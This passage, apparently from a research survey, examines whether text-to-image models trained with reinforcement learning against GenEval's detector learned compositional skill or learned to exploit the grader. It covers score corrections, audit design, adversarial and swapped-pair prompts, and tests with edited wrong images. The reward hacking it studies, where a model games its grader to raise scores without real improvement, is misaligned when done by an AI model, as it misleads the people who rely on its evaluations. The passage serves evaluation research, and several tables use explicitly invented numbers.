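Most human evaluations of models after reinforcement learning don't test whether benchmark gains came from learning the grader rather than the skill. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight evaluators compared images from three training methods without knowing which was which. They preferred the paper's own method 51.4% of the time, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. But the reward was PickScore rather than a compositional grader, the evaluators judged quality, prompt match and appeal together, and the reported results leave out the base model. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) studied reward hacking with a reward for legible text. Its human check covered 30 prompts, and the only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

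*GDRO* (2026) examines versions of FLUX.1 trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's reward. It shows examples where the reward conflicts with human perception, but its measurements come from UnifiedReward, not from people. During training, the scores for coherence and style fell while the score for matching the prompt rose. The paper treats this rise as a symptom of hacking and leaves the prompt-matching score out of its corrected measure. A real improvement in composition would also raise that score, and only people could determine whether the rise came from hacking or from better composition.

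Bhatnagar's labels are therefore the most direct human evidence on the central case, but they are for images made from new prompts, and another model had already selected the base images. No published audit seems to test the jump from 63% to 95% by checking ordinary images from both models on the official prompts.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If the grader's error rates are known, the score formula can be turned around to estimate the true share of correct images, p. Statisticians call the pass rate for correct images the sensitivity, and the rejection rate for wrong ones the specificity. In the earlier notation, these are a and 1 − b. Then

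p = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that mark answers, and it works just as well for a detector that marks images. The table applies it to the two scores in the central case, using invented error rates.

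| Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.06, which is impossible |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

If both rates were 0.90 for the base model, training must have changed them. The last two rows show how much the true gain then depends on the specificity. It is about 29 points in one row, where the score is nearly right, and 17 points in the other, where the grader passes four out of five wrong images.

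Error rates measured once probably can't be used for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid for new data as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and training against a grader is likely to break that condition.

Bhatnagar's figures show how this correction can go wrong. Correcting the trained model's score of 70.4% with the pass rates measured on the base images, 78.9% and 13.6%, would put the true share at 87%, but people found 75.9%. The trained model's lead would be about 17 points, even further from the human figure than the uncorrected lead.

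Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with language models that answered exam questions. Correcting two models' scores with shared grader error rates gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. The correction formula divides any mismatch in error rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the resulting error grows as the grader gets worse. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

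### Designing a sound audit

An audit of a trained model therefore needs human labels for both models. The auditor should mix the two sets of images and hide which model made each one, along with the grader's verdict. Blinding will be imperfect because the trained model's plain backgrounds are easy to recognise, but giving each annotator only one image per prompt would at least prevent direct comparisons.

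The format of the question can change which model human raters favour. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected over 100,000 ratings of four image models in four formats: scoring on a five-point scale, marking each word of the prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about its parts, and choosing between two images side by side. For one pair of models on one set of prompts, raters favoured one model when marking words and the other when comparing images side by side, while the other two formats showed no significant difference.

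Questions about parts of the prompt also gave more consistent answers. Wiles and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two formats that check parts scored between 0.57 and 0.82 for every model and prompt set, while side-by-side choice fell below 0.5 in half of its comparisons. For a benchmark like GenEval, this result supports asking about each atom and counting an image as correct only if every atom is correct. A separate question about quality, as in the 2025 audit, keeps a deformed but recognisable bear from being marked as missing.

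More annotators won't resolve disputes about meaning. The auditor must decide in advance whether a toy bear is a bear, whether "above" can mean resting on top, and whether an extra object makes an image wrong. These decisions can change the result by several points, so the auditor should publish them, ideally with the scores under each reading. Wiles and colleagues found that annotation formats agreed more often after they dropped prompts on which annotators disagreed, but dropping those prompts may also make the test easier.

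#### Sampling passes and failures separately

For a model that scores 95%, about 2,101 of the benchmark's 2,212 images pass and 111 fail. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 failures, too few to measure false rejections. *EPIC*, which had a model recheck failures only, has the opposite problem, and the paper itself notes that the resulting figure isn't a false-rejection rate. It is better to sample both groups and weight the results:

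p = score × (share of passes that people accept) + (1 − score) × (share of failures that people accept)

Here is an invented audit of this kind.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the grader | 63% | 95% |
| Passes that people accept | 291 of 300 | 294 of 300 |
| Failures that people accept | 90 of 300 | 67 of 111 |
| True share of correct images | 72% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 97% |
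| Specificity | 93% | 51% |

The true gain is 24 points, and the remaining eight come from fewer false rejections. False acceptances make up 1.9% of all images for both models, so the fall in specificity isn't evidence of exploitation. Specificity fell because training removed most of the wrong images that the grader rejects, so the ones it accepts are now a larger share of the few wrong images left. An audit should therefore also report false acceptances as a share of all images.

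This design is also more precise than a random sample. For the base model, 600 labelled images give a margin of error of about 2.3 points on the true share, compared with 3.6 for a random sample of the same size. The whole audit covers 1,011 images, each labelled by three annotators. That makes 3,033 annotations, about an eighth as many as in the 2025 audit.

#### How many images are enough

If people check n images that the grader passed and find no false acceptances, then with 95% confidence the share of false acceptances among all passes is below about 3/n. The exact limit is 9.5% for 30 images, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. Zhang and Liu used the same calculation to put an upper limit on the success rate on prompts that the base model never solved.

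A sample of 300 of the trained model's passes would easily distinguish between the last two rows of the correction table. At a specificity of 0.6, about 2% of the passes would be wrong, and the auditor should find six or seven. At 0.2, 14% would be wrong, and the auditor should find about 42.

Annotators' own mistakes limit what such small numbers can show. In the 2025 audit, all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of images. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each had an error rate of about 5%. A single annotator would then wrongly reject about 15 of 300 correct passes, too many to detect a true false-acceptance rate of 1%. A majority of three would wrongly reject only two or three. In practice, annotators tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous images, so the majority will be wrong more often than this. Rechecking every apparent false acceptance takes little work and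 removes most of the problem.

#### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

When the auditor has labelled a random sample, prediction-powered inference can make better use of it. The method starts from the human result and adjusts it with the grader's verdicts. In the version that Fiedler recommends,

p = human acceptance rate in the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all images − grader's pass rate in the sample)

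The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. In an invented example, people accept 76% of 400 labelled images. The grader passes 72% of those images but only 70% of the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. With λ = 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.76 + 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.72), or 74.8%.

If the grader's error rates are similar to those Bhatnagar measured for the trained model, 400 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Adding the grader's verdicts on 2,212 images reduces the margin to about three points, the same as roughly 750 human labels alone would give. A grader that agreed less well with people would reduce the margin less, but it wouldn't bias the result, because the human labels determine the estimate's overall level.

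This protection depends on the labelled images being a random sample of the images being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when the two sets differ, so labels on the base model's images can't replace labels on the trained model's images. The margins of error also assume that images are independent, but GenEval's four images for each prompt tend to succeed or fail together. To account for this, the auditor can either label just one image per prompt or estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, keeping both models' images for each prompt together.

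## Prompts designed to separate the skill from the grader

Even a perfect audit of GenEval's official prompts would not fully show whether a model has learned the skill or the grader, because most of those prompts ask for pictures that suit the detector anyway. For "a photo of a bench left of a bear", an image with the two well apart on a plain background is correct. A model that can place objects in any scene may draw the same image as a model that can produce only this layout.

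An adversarial prompt is one that should lead those two models to draw different images. The examples below are invented, except for the suitcase and the lamp. The last column is a guess about an extreme case, a model that has learned only what the grader rewards.

| What the prompt tests | Example | With the skill | With only the grader learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | a suitcase under a table | a suitcase between the table's legs | two objects drawn apart |
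| Class names | a purple toy bear | a toy | an animal |
| Viewpoint | four giraffes seen from directly above | four backs and necks | four giraffes from the side |
| Style | a pencil sketch of a bench left of a bear | a sketch | something close to a photograph |
| Background | a bench left of a bear in a crowded market | stalls and shoppers around both | both on a plain background |
| Negation | a desk without a lamp | a desk with no lamp | a desk and a lamp |

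GenEval's grader can't score the images for most of these prompts, so people have to. The grader has no rule for viewpoint, style or background, and it may mark the correct picture of the suitcase as wrong.

### Reversing what suits the detector

The prompt-rewriting instructions in *Lens* show what suits the detector. They call for flat, front-facing compositions, objects that don't overlap, several objects of one kind in a row or grid, neutral lighting and plain settings. They rule out reflected or printed copies of an object and tricks of perspective. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts, the Lens model's GenEval score rose from 84.3% to 93.0%, although clearer wording may explain part of that rise. Reversing each rule gives a kind of adversarial prompt.

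Prompts that require overlap are the most direct reversal, but they need careful wording. Some people would accept a suitcase floating below a complete table as "under" it, so a model could pass without drawing the natural scene. The prompt "a suitcase between the legs of a table" avoids this ambiguity. In Zhang and Liu's images for "a dog right of a tie", the trained model draws the two apart. Asking both models for "a dog wearing a tie" would show whether the trained model can still put them together. If it drew a dog beside a tie, it would have learned to separate objects regardless of the request.

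Class names matter because training can pull a model towards the detector's labels, as the purple bear example showed. A good test includes a prompt for each meaning, such as "a purple toy bear" and "a purple grizzly bear". A model that draws an animal both times no longer distinguishes between them. The detector has no label for objects outside COCO's 80 classes, such as a koala, so it can only miss them or mislabel them, perhaps as "bear" or "teddy bear".

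*GenSpace* (2025) tests viewpoint with 36 small tasks on camera position, object pose, size, distance, and relations that depend on the viewer or on an object's own orientation. If a bear faces the camera, a dog on the bear's left side appears on the right of the picture. GenEval's rule for "left of" would mark that image wrong because it compares the objects' bounding boxes in the picture and ignores which way the bear faces.

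Prompts that ask for a detailed background test whether the model relies on plain layouts. *GDRO* shows images that got full marks on GenEval after losing most of their detail. Annotators can't mark that loss as an error when the prompt is an ordinary one that doesn't mention the background. If the prompt asks for a crowded market, an empty backdrop is an error. The annotators also need a rule for whether background objects count towards the number requested, because many people would consider a second bench among the stalls part of the market.

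### Swapped pairs

A swapped pair consists of a prompt such as "a brown dog and a black cat" and its reverse, "a black dog and a brown cat". The model gets credit only if both images are right. A model that always draws a brown dog and a black cat gets half the prompts right but none of the pairs. One that assigns the two colours at random also gets half the prompts right, but only a quarter of the pairs.

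Zhang and Liu's position results allow a rough version of this test. They cover images in which the detector found each object exactly once, and the table shows how often those objects were arranged as requested.

| Relation | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| left of | 21% | 100% |
| right of | 21% | 96% |
| above | 62% | 99% |
| below | 45% | 99% |

A model that ignored the direction word would draw the same mix of layouts for "left of" and "right of", so its two success rates could add up to at most 100%. The trained model's rates add up to 196%. The comparison is rough because the prompts for each direction name different objects, but a fixed bias towards one layout can't explain a total that high. The base model's rates for "above" and "below" add up to 107%, barely over the 100% limit for a model that ignores the word.

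Swapped pairs therefore give good evidence that the trained model follows the direction word. They don't show whether it can follow it outside a plain scene, because a model that always separates the objects can pass both prompts in a pair.

### Several relations, larger counts and negation

Adding objects and relations makes a prompt harder, but the test is independent of the original grader only if the grader changes too. PosEval, a benchmark from *Stitch* (2025), extends GenEval's position task to up to four objects and four relations, but it still uses Mask2Former, the detector that supplied the reward in the central case. A model whose images suit that detector would keep its advantage.

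*Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) replaced the detector with CLIPSeg, which can outline any object named in text, and one author also marked images by hand. With three objects and two relations, the scores were 28% by program and 29% by hand. With four objects and three relations, both were 12%, and with five objects they were 10% and 7%. The close totals are some evidence that the program scores accurately, but its false acceptances and false rejections could be cancelling out.

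Larger counts are hard for both the detector and the image model. People would therefore need to recount the images of five and six objects from Liu and colleagues' transfer test before treating that partial success as a separate test of skill.

Negated prompts work against another habit that the reward encourages. GenEval's prompts never exclude anything, so training on them always rewards drawing the objects they name. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven image models. The cup must appear in both cases, so a model can't pass by leaving it out. Average accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the colour was negated. When a prompt combined two positive and two negated statements, the best model got 8.4% of images right.

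Failing at negation is weak evidence of exploitation, however, because it is common. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) found low sensitivity to negation in every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In 8% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, the negated concept appeared equally under the negated and the positive prompt. Failures by a model trained on GenEval would point to the training only if the model did worse than its own base model.

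### GenEval 2

The main published set of harder compositional prompts is GenEval 2, from Kamath and colleagues. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: "three", "pink", "pigs", "jumping over" and "sheep". The words "a" and "and" don't count.

The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them from COCO, and counts from two to seven. Its 18 attributes include materials and patterns as well as colours. Six of its nine relations are spatial, including "under", "in front of" and "behind", where a correct image often has overlapping objects. The other three are verbs: "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over". Templates combine the words at random into prompts like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", except that verbs link only animals.

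GenEval 2 covers overlap, new object classes, larger counts and several relations at once. Its templates don't include negation, drawing styles, camera angles or requested backgrounds. GenEval++, the harder version of GenEval from the Echo-4o project, is a smaller alternative. *FiRe* (2026) describes it as 280 prompts in seven task types that combine colours, counts, sizes and positions in more demanding ways.

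Human annotators scored half of GenEval 2, one per image, by marking each atom that the image showed correctly. Qwen-Image did best when it used rewritten prompts, getting 85.3% of atoms but only 35.8% of whole prompts correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of atoms and 32.3% of whole prompts correct.

Most of the gap between the two kinds of score arises because a prompt succeeds only if every atom is right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with n atoms would succeed with probability 0.853^n, which is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten. The average over all eight lengths is 38%, close to the 35.8% that people found. So a model can score low on whole prompts without being especially weak at combining atoms, although some atoms are much harder than others. The table shows the percentage that people marked as correct.

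| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The benchmark's automatic grader, Soft-TIFA, follows the same pattern except on verbs. Across FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, its verb scores averaged 31.4, while people's averaged 65.0. A model trained on this grader could gain many points by drawing the kind of chase the grader recognises, without drawing more chases that people would accept.

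### Where newer models stand

Image models released since 2025 are better, but it is still easy to write prompts they fail. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) tested more than 20 models on 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible. The prompts include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a model meets every requirement.

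| Model | Strict score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the image | 40.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 5.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.0 |

These scores aren't comparable with those on GenEval 2, because many of the tasks test reasoning as much as drawing. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks that require a calculation, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial tasks. The image model could apparently draw many of the answers it couldn't work out.

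GenOlympiad's grader locates the relevant objects, marks them on the image and then checks the marks. On 117 questions of this kind, it agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the same vision-language model answered directly. If the grader can't locate the objects, it leaves the task out of the score. This happened less often with images from stronger models, and Hu and colleagues suggest that later training may have made those models' objects easier to locate. A preference for easily located objects could therefore affect which tasks count, even on a benchmark this different from GenEval.

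GenOlympiad is too hard to be much use in the central case. The base model scores close to zero, and a trained model that also scored close to zero could have a real but modest skill or none.

### Showing the grader wrong images

The converse test changes the images and does not use the image model. Researchers edit a correct image so that one atom is wrong, have people confirm the error, and then run the grader on the edited image. The share of these images that pass is the false-acceptance rate for that kind of error.

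In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language graders catch errors in images. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate images from 750 prompts and edit them, and had annotators check each edit. The edits added or removed objects, moved them, changed their colours or inserted something the prompt had forbidden. Four leading models graded the images, and in some settings they failed to penalise more than half of the errors. Sometimes a grader described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. The graders did better when they compared the correct and edited images side by side, but a reward usually has to score each image on its own.

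*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) defines 27 kinds of failure in generated images, uses prompts likely to cause them, and tests whether vision-language models can identify them. One of the five image models it tests is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so researchers could run the same prompts on the version trained against GenEval's detector.

For GenEval's own grader, three kinds of edit would be especially useful:

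- Surplus objects. Add a fifth giraffe to a picture of four, then make it smaller and more blurred in steps. The grader should stop counting it when its confidence falls below 0.9. If people can still see it clearly at that point, a model could exploit the gap. On prompts outside the counting task, the official rule accepts extra objects by design, so only the stricter training reward needs this test.
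- Pictures of objects. Replace the bear with a poster of a bear, or one of the giraffes with its reflection. The Lens instructions forbid such copies, presumably because the detector would count them. If it does, it should also accept a poster as the fourth giraffe.
- Written labels. Put the word "purple" on a black suitcase and see whether CLIP changes its answer. A second copy with an unrelated word would show whether the meaning matters or just the added clutter. For a grader that answers questions, the equivalent is the word "four" under three giraffes.

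The wording of a question can also cause errors when the image stays the same. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision-language models pairs of questions, such as whether a bench was wooden and whether it was non-wooden. All eight agreed with people less on the negated form, by up to 0.19 on Cohen's kappa. The researchers' own grader, which uses a newer object detector instead of questions, agreed with people about as well as the best of these models did. But people rejected about a fifth of the images it passed, so training against a modern detector can still reinforce many false acceptances.

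A high false-acceptance rate shows that a grader can be exploited, but a model exploits it only if it draws the kinds of images the grader wrongly accepts. For example, a detector might accept every poster of a bear as a bear, while the trained model never draws one. The edits are therefore most informative when they start from the trained model's own images and someone then searches its ordinary output for the errors that passed.

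### A paired comparison

A model may score low on adversarial prompts because it learned to exploit the grader or because the prompts are harder. To tell which, researchers need to test the base model as well, and to include ordinary prompts that resemble the adversarial ones as closely as possible.

Suppose evaluators write 200 pairs of prompts. One pair is "a bench left of a bear in an empty snowfield" and "a bench left of a bear in a crowded market". Both prompts are longer than GenEval's and unlike its templates, but only the second rules out a plain background. Each model draws one image per prompt, and people who don't know which model drew each image check the objects, their arrangement and the setting. The results below are invented.

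| Prompts | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 points |
| Adversarial | 56 of 200 (28%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 14 points |

The result is the difference of the differences:

(42 − 28) − (70 − 30) = −26 points

If the gain had carried over fully to busy scenes, the result would be near zero, but about two thirds of the gain disappeared. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 points if the images are independent, which is small enough to detect an effect of this size. With 50 pairs, the margin would be about 26 points, as large as the effect.

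The two sets should be about equally hard for the base model, as they are in this example. In the ordinary row, training multiplied the odds of success by 5.4. If the base model had succeeded on only 5% of the adversarial prompts, the same factor would have raised that to 22%, a gain of 17 points. The difference of differences would then have been −23 points, almost the same as before, even though training had improved the odds equally on both sets. In the table, the odds on the adversarial prompts improved by a factor of only 1.9, which is better evidence that some of what the model learned did not carry over to them.

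Elfatairy and colleagues give a real example of how starting scores affect such comparisons. Changing a single statement from positive to negated lowered FLUX.2-klein's score from 72.8% to 29.0%, but Janus-Pro's only from 55.2% to 54.8%. They warn against ranking models by the size of the drop, because a model that scores low on the positive prompts can't drop as far.

Researchers can match prompts for difficulty by generating some images with the base model and choosing pairs with similar success rates. They should then generate new images for the comparison. If they reused the first images, the success rates of prompts chosen because of a lucky or unlucky first sample would move back towards their true values in later samples and distort the result.

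Simpler control prompts can show which part of a request causes a failure. *Color Bind* (2025) pairs prompts such as "a skyblue colored backpack and a hotpink colored chair" with the backpack alone. If a model can't draw the sky-blue backpack by itself, its failure on the full prompt doesn't show that it assigns colours to the wrong objects. In the market example, the control is "a crowded market" without the bench and the bear. A trained model that can no longer draw the market has lost something more general than the ability to place objects in it.

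No one seems to have published this comparison for the central model. Even a clearly negative result would not by itself show that the model had exploited the grader. People scored the ordinary images too, so the 40-point gain in the example is real on those prompts, even if the model learned the skill only for plain scenes. Running GenEval's detector on the same ordinary images would show whether there was also exploitation. If the detector's scores showed a gain of 60 points and people's scores showed 40, the next step would be to look at the images on which they disagreed.
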